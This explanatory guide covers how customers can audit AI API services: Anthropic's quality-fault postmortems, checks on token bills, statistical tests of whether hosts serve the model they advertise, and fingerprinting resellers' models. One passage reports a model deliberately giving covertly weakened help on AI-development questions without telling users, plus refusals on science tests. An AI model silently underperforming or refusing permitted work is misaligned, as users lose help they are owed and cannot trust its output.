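According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August 2025, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of people affected can be much higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. Even at a steady risk of 0.8%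 per message, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of being affected at least once.

The compiler bug's history goes back further, to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token because different steps of the calculation ran at different precisions. It added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a second bug. Unrelated operations could affect whether that bug appeared, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

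Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems customers use.

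The 2026 faults were in products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that high effort sometimes made Claude Code think for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so the company lowered the default effort level. Three weeks later, it tried to make idle sessions cheaper to resume by clearing old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn, so Claude continued without its reasoning for earlier choices. Two unrelated internal experiments helped hide the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

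The instruction added in April told Claude to keep final answers under about 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An ordinary user testing with 100 questions would have been unlikely to detect a drop that small.

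Users noticed both declines before Anthropic's tests reproduced them. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on the company's post of the same name, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the harness, not the models. He estimated that he spent more time in sessions left idle for an hour or longer than in new ones. A test made of single questions in new sessions would have missed the reasoning bug. A test through the API would have missed all of the 2026 faults, because none of them affected the API. People who mostly use an app should therefore run at least part of their test in the app and include a few long conversations that they leave and resume.

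In the 2025 routing fault, once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. A tester who sends a hundred questions in one sitting might therefore learn more about one server than about the service. It is better to spread the questions over several days and start new sessions.

### Did Anthropic reduce quality on purpose?

Many users suspected that it had. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that demand for Claude had soared, while Anthropic had announced fewer multibillion-dollar data-centre deals than some rivals. The company had also had outages and tightened usage limits at busy times. Lower effort uses less computing, so Anthropic had an obvious motive to reduce it. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in a memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity, but a competitor's sales argument is weak evidence.

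The effort change was deliberate, and Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that users had complained about token use and that a pop-up had announced the change. Users could switch back to high effort in Claude Code, but Nolan found that some customers of Anthropic's other apps could not. Anthropic's statement that "we never intentionally degrade our models" is accurate here only if "models" means the weights and not the settings.

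Most of the other faults fit the theory badly. Producing stray Thai characters saves no computing. The reasoning bug came from an attempt to save computing, but it also made the service reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in temporary storage. Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits faster.

A widely shared analysis, apparently by Stella Laurenzo of the chip maker AMD, found that between late February and early March, Claude had started reading fewer files before editing code. This change may have begun before the earliest cause Anthropic listed, which dates from 4 March. Cherny replied that the analysis probably misread some data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. That is possible, but hiding the reasoning also made his claim harder for users to check.

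Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that in June 2026 Anthropic deliberately made its new model give worse help with building advanced AI systems, without telling the user. The company had disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, it apologised and agreed to make the restriction visible. Its stated purpose was to avoid speeding up reckless developers rather than to save computing power, but the episode makes it harder to accept a blanket denial that answers are ever secretly weakened.

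In 2025 Anthropic made a narrower denial, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The published causes are consistent with that, and customers can partly test it by running the same questions at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. Consistently lower quality at busy hours would be evidence against the denial, although a routing fault like the one in 2025 could also cause it. If no difference appears, there could still be one too small for the test to detect.

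### Versions, routing and retirement

Many APIs offer a model under both a general name and a dated one. The general name may switch to a newer version without any change in the customer's software, while the dated name should keep pointing to the same release. Asking for the dated name, which is called pinning, prevents an unexpected upgrade, but it wouldn't have prevented the 2025 faults, which came from the servers, or the 2026 faults, which came from the harness.

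The tester should save the model name returned with each answer, and the system fingerprint field if there is one. Lin and colleagues treat a change in the fingerprint as good evidence that a different model may be answering. The fingerprint isn't always available. A sample response in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has the model name o4-mini-2025-04-16 but a blank fingerprint. A dishonest reseller could also fake either field.

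A pinned version lasts only until the vendor retires it. Before relying on one, a customer should check the terms for the minimum notice period and make sure that someone will see the retirement notice. The best time to compare the old version with its replacement is while both are available, using the same questions on the same days. The replacement may also need different prompts. Opus 4.7 was wordier than its predecessor, and when Anthropic tried to correct this with a single instruction, the instruction made its code worse. Nobody outside the vendor can rerun a retired version, so the tester should keep its answers as well as its scores.

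Some services choose a model for each request. Fable 5 passed certain biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model and notified the user. *Anthropic reverses course on hidden AI restrictions following developer backlash* reports that after the June dispute, the apps also visibly switched flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8, while the API refused them and returned a reason.

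Refusals and switches to a weaker model can matter a great deal in some lines of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93% on a graduate-level science test, but 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. On a test of agents' work, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those that went to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8. A chemistry teacher could run into these restrictions every day while an office manager never does, and a private test built from each person's work would show the difference.

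### Uptime

A vendor that promises 99.9% uptime can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. At 99% the allowance is 7.2 hours, and at 99.99% it is about 4 minutes. OpenAI described one ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes, caused by a change that sent too much traffic to too few machines. That outage alone would use up nearly all of a month's allowance at 99.9%.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at once. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives times from the companies' own status pages. A routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT from about 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time, and more errors followed. Some Grok services had trouble for about three and a half hours. Claude's errors ended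 by 9:16. They started at around 6:30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*.

The company reported "elevated errors" for Claude during those 166 minutes, which means some requests still worked. If every request had failed, Claude's uptime for a 30-day month would have been at most 99.6%. Vendors may count partial outages differently, so a customer should log its own requests and calculate the share that failed or took too long.

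The overlap also matters to anyone who pays for a second vendor as a backup. If two services are each down 0.4% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down at once for about 40 seconds a month. On 3 September, the first ChatGPT fault alone overlapped with Claude's for 34 minutes. One overlap doesn't prove that failures usually coincide, but it is a reason to ask which suppliers the two services share. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to "compute partners". Earlier in the year, Anthropic had agreed to rent computing from SpaceXAI. However, OpenAI blamed a routing error of its own, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

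An office that can wait until the afternoon for a contract summary may not need a backup service. An office that does need one should run its private test on the backup every month to make sure it can read the contracts if the main service goes down.

### Checking a token bill

A customer can check the arithmetic on a bill without trusting the vendor's total. The API normally returns three counts with each answer: input tokens, output tokens, and cached tokens, which are input that the service has recently processed and usually charges less for. Lin and colleagues calculate the expected cost of a call as

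C = (n_in − n_cached) × p_in + n_cached × p_cached + n_out × p_out,

where each n is a token count and each p is the published price per token. Suppose a call uses 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 of them cached, and 500 output tokens. At $2 per million for new input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, it should cost 1.06 cents. If the vendor forgets the cache discount, it will charge 2.5 cents.

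The customer then adds up the calls and compares the total with the invoice. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* explains how to download up to a year of records and says to use the cost file for amounts billed. The records use full days in UTC, so an office in California that closes its log at midnight local time will see small differences that are not billing errors.

This catches wrong prices and wrong sums, but it assumes the token counts are correct. Customers can fairly easily count input tokens themselves, since they have the text, if the developer has published the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). OpenAI also provides a counting tool, but its result is still the vendor's own count. Hidden instructions and tool descriptions add tokens, so the count of a customer who uses the model through an app is unlikely to match exactly.

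Output tokens are harder to check, because a model can produce the same visible text from different numbers of tokens. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* proposes a test for a trusted auditor. The auditor must know the model's probabilities, so the test suits open-weight models best. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and compares this with the number reported. A running score starts at 1, rises when the vendor reports too many tokens and falls when it reports too few. The auditor flags the vendor if the score passes 20, which happens to an honest vendor at most 5% of the time. In experiments, the method caught simulated cheats within about 70 answers.

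A vendor could also report every token honestly but make the model say more than it needs to. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, test for this with 40 calls, sending each of 20 questions once as written and once with a request that should produce a longer answer. A normal service writes much more when given the request, while one that already pads its answers has less room to grow. Comparing two answers to the same question removes most of the effect of the question's difficulty, as in a test of accuracy.

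The method flagged 7 of 15 third-party services. Chen and colleagues say this is not conclusive evidence of deliberate padding, because they could not see how the services worked. The method flagged none of the four services advertising GPT-4o mini but seven of the other eleven, and most of those advertised newer GPT models. The test's thresholds came from open-weight models, so newer GPT models may react differently to the request, which is another reason for caution. This can't fully explain the flags, because services advertising the same model, such as GPT-5.4, got different results.

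### Paying for reasoning that nobody can see

Models that reason before answering often produce far more tokens than the customer sees. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that the API hides these reasoning tokens but customers pay for them at the output price, and that a single answer may need from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. In the sample response from Wang and colleagues, the customer paid for 2,950 tokens, of which 2,624 (89%) were hidden reasoning.

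A user can quickly check reported token counts by subtracting the reasoning tokens from the output tokens and seeing whether the remainder roughly matches the length of the visible answer. The total may be slightly higher because of other invisible tokens, according to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. But a remainder of thousands of tokens for a one-line answer is reason to complain. If the numbers match, the vendor's report is consistent, but the reasoning count could still be false.

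*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes between reporting tokens that never existed and generating useless ones to pad the reasoning. Researchers have proposed ways to detect both. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the vendor makes a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token and combines the fingerprints into one short code. An auditor requests a random sample of the fingerprints, confirms that they match the code, and checks whether the hidden text seems relevant to the answer. The system, which needs the vendor's cooperation, caught up to 94.7% of simulated cheating, but only 40.1% when the vendor had forged a tenth of the tokens.

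Wang and colleagues instead train a small model to predict the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, using training examples that the vendor has to supply. In one test, its prediction was within 33% of the true amount 64% of the time. That is too rough to support a dispute over a single charge, though errors may partly cancel over thousands of requests.

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then attacked these two systems and the running-score test as a dishonest vendor might. They inflated token counts by an average of 1,469% against CoIn, 247% against the prediction method and 51% against the running score. At the highest rate, a reasoning bill that should be $100 becomes about $1,569. The results show that an audit gives little assurance when the vendor supplies the evidence, but the attacks were on research systems and don't show what any real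 vendor does. Hoque and colleagues recommend hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs or having a third party run the request again.

Most customers have none of those, but they can set a spending cap and compare services by the cost of a correct answer. If one service charges $10 for a private test and gets 160 of 200 questions right, each correct answer costs 6.25 cents. If another charges $8 for the same test and gets 100 right, the bill is smaller but each correct answer costs 8 cents. Customers can make this comparison without knowing how many of the tokens were necessary.

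## Checking that a host runs the open-weight model it names

A private test of how well a service reads contracts doesn't show whether the host is running the model it advertises. If that model is open-weight, anyone with suitable hardware can check by running a trusted copy and giving it and the host the same prompts. If the host's answers differ from the copy's by more than chance can explain, something about the host's service is different.

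*From Models to Services* (2026) surveys methods for checking what a host serves. Among them, only this comparison works without the host's cooperation. With a closed model, the test can only compare an API's current answers with its earlier ones. It can't check a bill for either open or closed models.

Running the reference can be expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page for a recent open-weight model, lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for any text. A tester can avoid this cost by reusing someone else's reference answers or by using the developer's own API as the reference.

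These tests need API access, so the office manager can't run them from inside her contract app, but the app's maker can. If the maker buys through a reseller such as OpenRouter, it must first restrict its requests to one host, or it won't know which company was responsible for a failed test.

### Model Equality Testing

An honest host can answer the same question in different ways, so the tester has to compare many answers from each side. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, describe a test that works like this:

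1. Choose 20 to 25 prompts that resemble the work the model will do.
2. Send each prompt about ten times to the host and ten times to the reference, with the same temperature and length limit.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt two at a time. The similarity of a pair, k, is the number of positions at which both answers have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the host's answers and the reference's.
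5. Shuffle the answers to find out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average k between two reference answers) + (average k between two host answers) − 2 × (average k between a reference answer and a host answer)

If the host and the reference run the same model, a host answer resembles a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. The MMD rises when answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources.

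Suppose one prompt asks for any three-letter noun. The reference returns "cat", "cat", "cat" and "car", and the host returns "dog", "dog", "dog" and "cat". The similarity of two answers is the number of positions where their letters match, which is two for "cat" and "car" and zero for "cat" and "dog". The average similarity is 2.5 between two reference answers, 1.5 between two host answers, and 0.69 between a reference answer and a host answer. The MMD is therefore 2.5 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.69, or about 2.6.

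To judge whether 2.6 is large, the tester removes the labels "host" and "reference", pools all eight answers and splits them into two groups of four. Ten of the 70 possible splits give an MMD of at least 2.6, so the p-value is 10/70, or 14%. If the host and the reference were the same, a gap at least this large would still appear 14% of the time, which is too often to accuse the host. With 16 answers from each side in the same proportions, the p-value would be below 0.1%. Real tests have too many possible splits to try them all, so the tester tries several hundred random ones.

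Counting matching positions is quick but crude. One extra character at the start of an answer shifts everything after it, so two otherwise identical answers may hardly match. The method also can't distinguish a model that answers "cat" or "dog" equally often from one that answers "cot" or "dag" equally often, because both models produce each letter equally often in each position. Gao and colleagues tried stricter measures that could tell such models apart, but with small samples these detected fewer of the changes a host is likely to make.

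### What the test can miss

Gao and colleagues measured the test's sensitivity by applying it to copies they had altered themselves. Its median detection rate was 77.4% with an average of ten answers per prompt, but the rate varied greatly between models.

| Model | 4-bit copy detected | 8-bit copy detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
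| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The full-precision models failed about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate the test allows. An 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B failed 8% of the time. If a host of that model passes, the tester has learned almost nothing about whether the host uses 8-bit weights, because a full-precision copy passes about 95% of the time and an 8-bit copy 92%.

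Those rates come from comparing answers token by token. Most APIs return plain text, and comparing it character by character makes small changes harder to detect. The character-level test still detected every swap between unrelated models, but it detected a swap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. Collecting five times as many answers recovers much of the lost sensitivity, and Gao and colleagues estimated that such a test would still cost less than $5.

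### Eleven of 31 endpoints in 2024

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" describes tests in the summer of 2024 of 31 endpoints at nine companies, each offering one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights. Each test had a 1% false-alarm rate and was repeated ten times, and at least half the repeats had to fail. The most expensive test cost 93 cents.

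Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Its answers also varied less than the reference's. For one prompt about a book, three sample answers all gave the same publisher and year. Either a different model or the right model at a lower temperature could cause this.

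None of the endpoints at Azure, DeepInfra, Together or Anyscale failed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's authors, co-founded Together, and the paper discloses this. Together was one of only two companies that had told customers about changes that could affect the models' answers. It had disclosed quantization but still passed, which fits the test's weakness at detecting some quantized models.

These results are more than two years old and are weak evidence of how the same companies run newer models. But they established that hosts of the same open-weight model could differ measurably, usually without telling their customers.

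### Ranking the host's answers

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs fewer calls to the host and is less sensitive to formatting. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference.

The host answers each prompt once, while the reference answers it 100 times. The tester then scores every answer by how improbable its tokens are under the reference. At each point in the answer, the reference ranks all possible next tokens from most to least probable. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that appear. An answer whose four tokens ranked 1st, 1st, 3rd and 1st scores 0.27. If they ranked 1st, 8th, 3rd and 20th, it scores 1.54.

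Next, the tester ranks the host's score against the 100 reference scores. A score higher than 70 of them has a rank of 0.7. If the host runs the right model, its answer comes from the same source as the reference answers, so its rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Across 100 prompts, about ten ranks should land in each tenth of that range. A host with badly rounded weights will choose unlikely tokens more often, so its ranks will bunch near 1. If it samples at too low a temperature, they will bunch near 0.

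The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching. It sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and compares each with where it would be if they were evenly spaced:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Four ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a total of 0.02, which is unremarkable. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, and evenly distributed ranks would produce a total that high less than 5% of the time.

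A full test takes 100 calls to the host and 10,000 short answers from the reference. One workstation graphics card could produce the reference answers for the small models in the paper. The tester needs probabilities from the reference but only ordinary text from the host. The prompts come from real conversations, which makes the test harder for the host to recognise.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods using 100 calls to the host for each. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model, from none to all. Averaged over those shares, the rank test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B 39% of the time, compared with 21% for MMD. For a 4-bit Llama model the two were almost equal, at 64% and 63%. Neither could reliably detect 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, so 100 calls are not enough for either test to show whether a host is secretly using 8-bit weights for those models.

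When Zhu and colleagues tested real services, MMD rejected Hugging Face's version of Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test rejected it only 19% of the time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers put it back, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%. A tester who had used only MMD might have mistaken this formatting difference for a swapped model and accused the company.

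### Average loss and extreme loss

If only a few of a host's machines are faulty, a test that combines all the host's answers could show a small average difference and miss the occasional very bad run. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues addressed this problem with Ventor-QTest, which reports two measures.

Average fidelity loss comes from 12 prompts that ask the model to choose a digit. The host answers each one 50 times, and the tester compares how often it chose each digit with the reference's probabilities. For one prompt, the loss is

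D = Σ p_host × ln(p_host / p_ref),

added up over the possible answers. If the reference chooses 1 and 2 equally often but the host chooses 1 for 80% of its answers, D is 0.19. Even a perfect host won't match the probabilities exactly in 50 tries, so the method subtracts the loss that chance would produce. The 600 calls cost about a third of a cent at the prices Wu and colleagues used.

The tester measures extreme fidelity loss on longer answers. The host writes 500 tokens, and the reference calculates the surprise of each one, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The tester subtracts the average surprise expected if the reference chose the tokens itself. The deviation for that run is the absolute value of the average difference over all 500 tokens. After 20 runs, the tester looks at the ones with the largest deviations. This takes 10,000 calls to the reference for each host,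 more than the other measure needs.

Wu and colleagues compared seven routes to DeepSeek V4 Flash against DeepSeek's official API, which was also one of the seven, as a control. They also ran Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in which an agent uses the command line.

| Route | Average loss | Extreme loss (95th percentile) | Terminal-Bench passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official API | −0.001 | 0.025 | 53.9% |
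| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.020 | 51.7% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.054 | 37.1% |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.026 | 59.6% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.017 | 42.7% |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.048 | 58.4% |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.022 | 50.6% |

Average loss at all six outside hosts differed from the official API's by far more than chance would explain. DeepInfra, the only one of the six that declared its precision (8-bit), came closest. The test can't show what caused the differences. Wu and colleagues' saved records omit top-p, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens, so different default values for it could explain part of the gap.

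The losses did not predict how well the hosts answered hard questions. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 graduate-level science questions, all seven routes scored between 69.7% and 74.7%, a range that chance could easily produce. Average loss did not predict Terminal-Bench results either. Aliyun had by far the largest average loss but passed almost as many tasks as the official API.

Extreme loss may matter more for long tasks, because an agent that makes many requests has more chances to hit a bad run. DigitalOcean had the highest extreme loss, and its pass rate fell from 82.6% on the shortest quarter of tasks to 13.6% on the longest. But longer tasks were harder on other routes too, and the average pass rate on five of them fell from 76.5% to 28.2%. DigitalOcean's largest deficit, 31 points, was in the second-shortest quarter, which would be unexpected if the damage simply grew with length.

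Timeouts may also explain the decline, since they accounted for 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures and a slow server can time out even when it runs the right model. StreamLake had nearly as much extreme loss as DigitalOcean but passed more tasks than the official API. The long-task decline therefore appeared at only one host, and Wu and colleagues present its link with extreme loss as a possibility to investigate. They also ran the fidelity tests and Terminal-Bench at different times, so the service may have changed in between.

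### Kimi's tests of its own hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, tests hosts on the abilities its customers use. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 requests in which the model can call tools, such as a web search. It checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does through the official API, and whether each call follows the tool's required format.

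The F1 score measures how closely the host and the official API agree on when to call a tool. Suppose the official API calls a tool on 1,000 requests, the host does so on 1,100, and 850 requests are in both groups. The host's precision, the share of its calls that match an official one, is 850/1,100, or 77%. Its recall, the share of official calls that it also made, is 850/1,000, or 85%. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 81%.

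A score of 81% is not necessarily poor, because even the official API scores below 100% when compared with itself. When Moonshot reran it, the average F1 was 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905, so the company set the pass marks at 73% and 80% respectively.

On 15 November 2025 Moonshot tested hosts of both models. It also ran vLLM and SGLang, two free programs for serving models. These are some of its results:

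| Host or software | K2 Thinking: F1 | K2 Thinking: correct format | K2 0905: F1 | K2 0905: correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Pass | 100% | Pass | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 86.9% | Pass | 100% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% (fail) | 96.5% | Pass | 100% |
| Chutes | 68.1% (fail) | 83.1% | Pass | 96.7% |
| Together | Pass | 84.6% | Pass | 72.0% |
| Groq | Not listed | Not listed | 69.5% (fail) | 100% |
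| Nebius | Not listed | Not listed | 50.6% (fail) | 84.5% |
| SGLang | Pass | 95.5% | Pass | 73.1% |
| vLLM | Pass | 87.2% | Pass | 76.0% |

A host's result for one model is weak evidence of how it will do with another. DeepInfra's tool calls were all correctly formatted with K2 0905, but about one in eight was malformed with K2 Thinking. Groq formatted every call correctly, but too often differed from the official API on when to make one. These models are now old, and a buyer needs results for the endpoint it plans to use.

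Moonshot sells access to the API that other hosts are measured against, so it benefits when they look worse. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) presents the results as a way to choose a provider and recommends the official API for tool calls. But the company published half the test requests, so others can check its results. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains how to run 2,000 of them against any endpoint with one command.

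In April 2026 Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a broader set of six checks, alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the faults each check is meant to find.

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the API enforces required settings such as temperature. A host must pass this before the others |
| OCRBench | Whether the service can read text in images, in about five minutes |
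| MMMU Pro | Whether the host prepares different kinds of images correctly |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics with very long answers, which can reveal memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss |
| Tool calls | F1 and correct format, as in the earlier verifier |
| SWE-bench | Programming work by an agent. Moonshot has not released this check |

The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, or 240 GPU-hours. The mathematics test averages 32 attempts at each problem, with up to about 98,000 tokens per answer. A host can reasonably run the full set before launching a model. A small customer would do better to run the tool-call test, or the five-minute image test if its work involves scanned contracts.

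### Differences that nobody intended

Some of the poor scores came from ordinary configuration mistakes. When users of K2 Thinking reported strange benchmark results, Moonshot found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. In response, it made its own API enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons before answering.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer ran the genuine K2 0905 weights and still got terrible results. Moonshot's API made 1,286 successful tool calls on the test. The engineer's first attempt made 218, and the investigation found three faults:

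- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply. Moonshot's template accepted this instruction without formally declaring it, and vLLM discards undeclared instructions for security reasons.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template then copied the list's computer code into the prompt.
- vLLM rejected valid tool calls if their labels had a slightly different form from the one it expected.

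Fixing the template raised the number of successful calls to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools not included in the current request. Moonshot's API has an extra program that prevents these errors, and vLLM lacked one. No one had changed the weights or tried to save money.

This may also explain some of the hosts' scores. On K2 0905, Together, Baseten, AtlasCloud and Volcengine all had 72% to 73% of calls in the correct format, almost the same as SGLang, so they may have been running standard software without Moonshot's extra program. This fits OpenRouter's experience that faulty parsers break tool calls more often than quantization does. Customers still get broken calls, but the remedy is a software fix, and publicly accusing the hosts of fraud would be unfair.

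Hidden instructions can cause differences too. *AgentProv* (2026) tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter and compared the input token count each host reported with its own count for the same messages. Five hosts reported extra tokens, which suggests that they had added a system prompt. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, and the rank test rejected four. Those five hosts might still have been running the right weights with a few extra lines of text.

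### How to read a failed test

A failed test means the host's answers differed from the reference's, on those prompts and during that period, by more than chance would usually produce. Before telling anyone, the tester should look for a mistake on their own side. One good check is to run the test on two copies of the reference. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same model on two kinds of GPU, the model passed, so they could be fairly confident that different hardware alone wasn't causing the other failures.

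The tester should also compare input token counts, as the AgentProv researchers did. Gao and colleagues learned from these counts that the hosts weren't using the standard Llama 3.1 template, which added the current date to every prompt. They changed their own template to match. Otherwise, honest hosts could have failed the test because of the date.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of hosts tested, as it does with the number of weeks. If someone tests 20 honest hosts at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. A failed test is therefore worth repeating on another day, which also shows whether the difference lasts. If the difference comes and goes, a few of the host's machines may be faulty.

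Next, the tester needs to know whether the difference does any harm. Gao and colleagues found that larger distances tended to go with larger differences in programming accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation. The tester can check directly by running the same private test on the host and the reference. If both read 170 of 200 contracts correctly, a difference in how they choose random digits is unlikely to matter to the office manager. If the host reads only 140 correctly, the app's maker should stop using it, whatever the cause.

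After that, it helps to ask the host what precision it uses, which version of the serving software it runs, what default settings it applies and whether it adds a system prompt. If it advertised 16-bit weights and admits to using 8-bit ones, it has broken a promise even if the answers are just as good. If it never stated a precision, the customer has less reason to complain. Intent is harder to establish from outside. A host that corrects a fault within days of a report was probably careless. If it keeps advertising 16-bit weights after admitting that it doesn't use them, it is deceiving its customers.

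The app's maker can act without settling that question. Other companies usually offer the same open-weight model, so the maker can test a second host with the reference answers it already has and move its traffic there.

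## Checking which model a reseller or closed service provides

Asking a model what it is gives a customer poor evidence of whether a reseller is really providing GPT-5, because a model generates its own name in the same way as any other text. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that gave a wrong name or developer. Microsoft's Phi-3 mini gave its name as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B gave its developer as DeepMind. A likely cause is that their training data included text written by other chatbots.

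A dishonest reseller can also tell a model what to say when users ask which model it is. Cai and colleagues put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the system prompts of three other models, and all three identified themselves correctly much less often. Sometimes a model still responded that Mistral had trained it. Honest app developers use similar instructions to give an assistant a brand name, so a wrong name doesn't show that anyone swapped the model.

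### Fingerprinting with eight questions

A model's false statements about itself can still help to identify it. When asked how big its training set was, a model will often make up an answer, but different models tend to make up different ones. A model's answers to chosen questions can therefore form a fingerprint, a pattern that helps to tell it from other models.

A good question for this purpose gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt or temperature. LLMmap uses such questions in four steps:

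1. Put the questions to many known models, under different system prompts and settings, and save the answers.
2. Train a classifier, a program that sorts answers by the model that wrote them.
3. Send the same questions to the service under test.
4. Let the classifier find the known model whose answers are closest, and note how close they are.

LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. It works without the model's weights or log probabilities, so the office manager could type the questions into her contract app, provided the app answers questions unrelated to contracts. She would also need a classifier that someone else had trained. Pasquini and colleagues say testers should get permission from the app's owner.

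LLMmap's result depends on which models are in its database. If the service runs a model that isn't there, the basic classifier still returns the closest match. A second version stores a signature for each new model, but somebody has to keep adding the signatures.

### Fingerprinting with one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much simpler questions, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own pattern of answers. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53, while GPT-4o divided most of its answers among 42, 37 and 57.

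The full test has ten tasks, including naming a colour, a city or the result of a coin flip, in each of four languages. That makes 40 questions. The tester asks each one about 15 times through the developer's own API, which serves as the reference, and then does the same through the reseller. Both sides use a temperature of 1 with reasoning turned off. For each question, the tester measures how far apart the two sets of answers are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

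JSD = ½ Σ p × log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ r × log₂(r/m)

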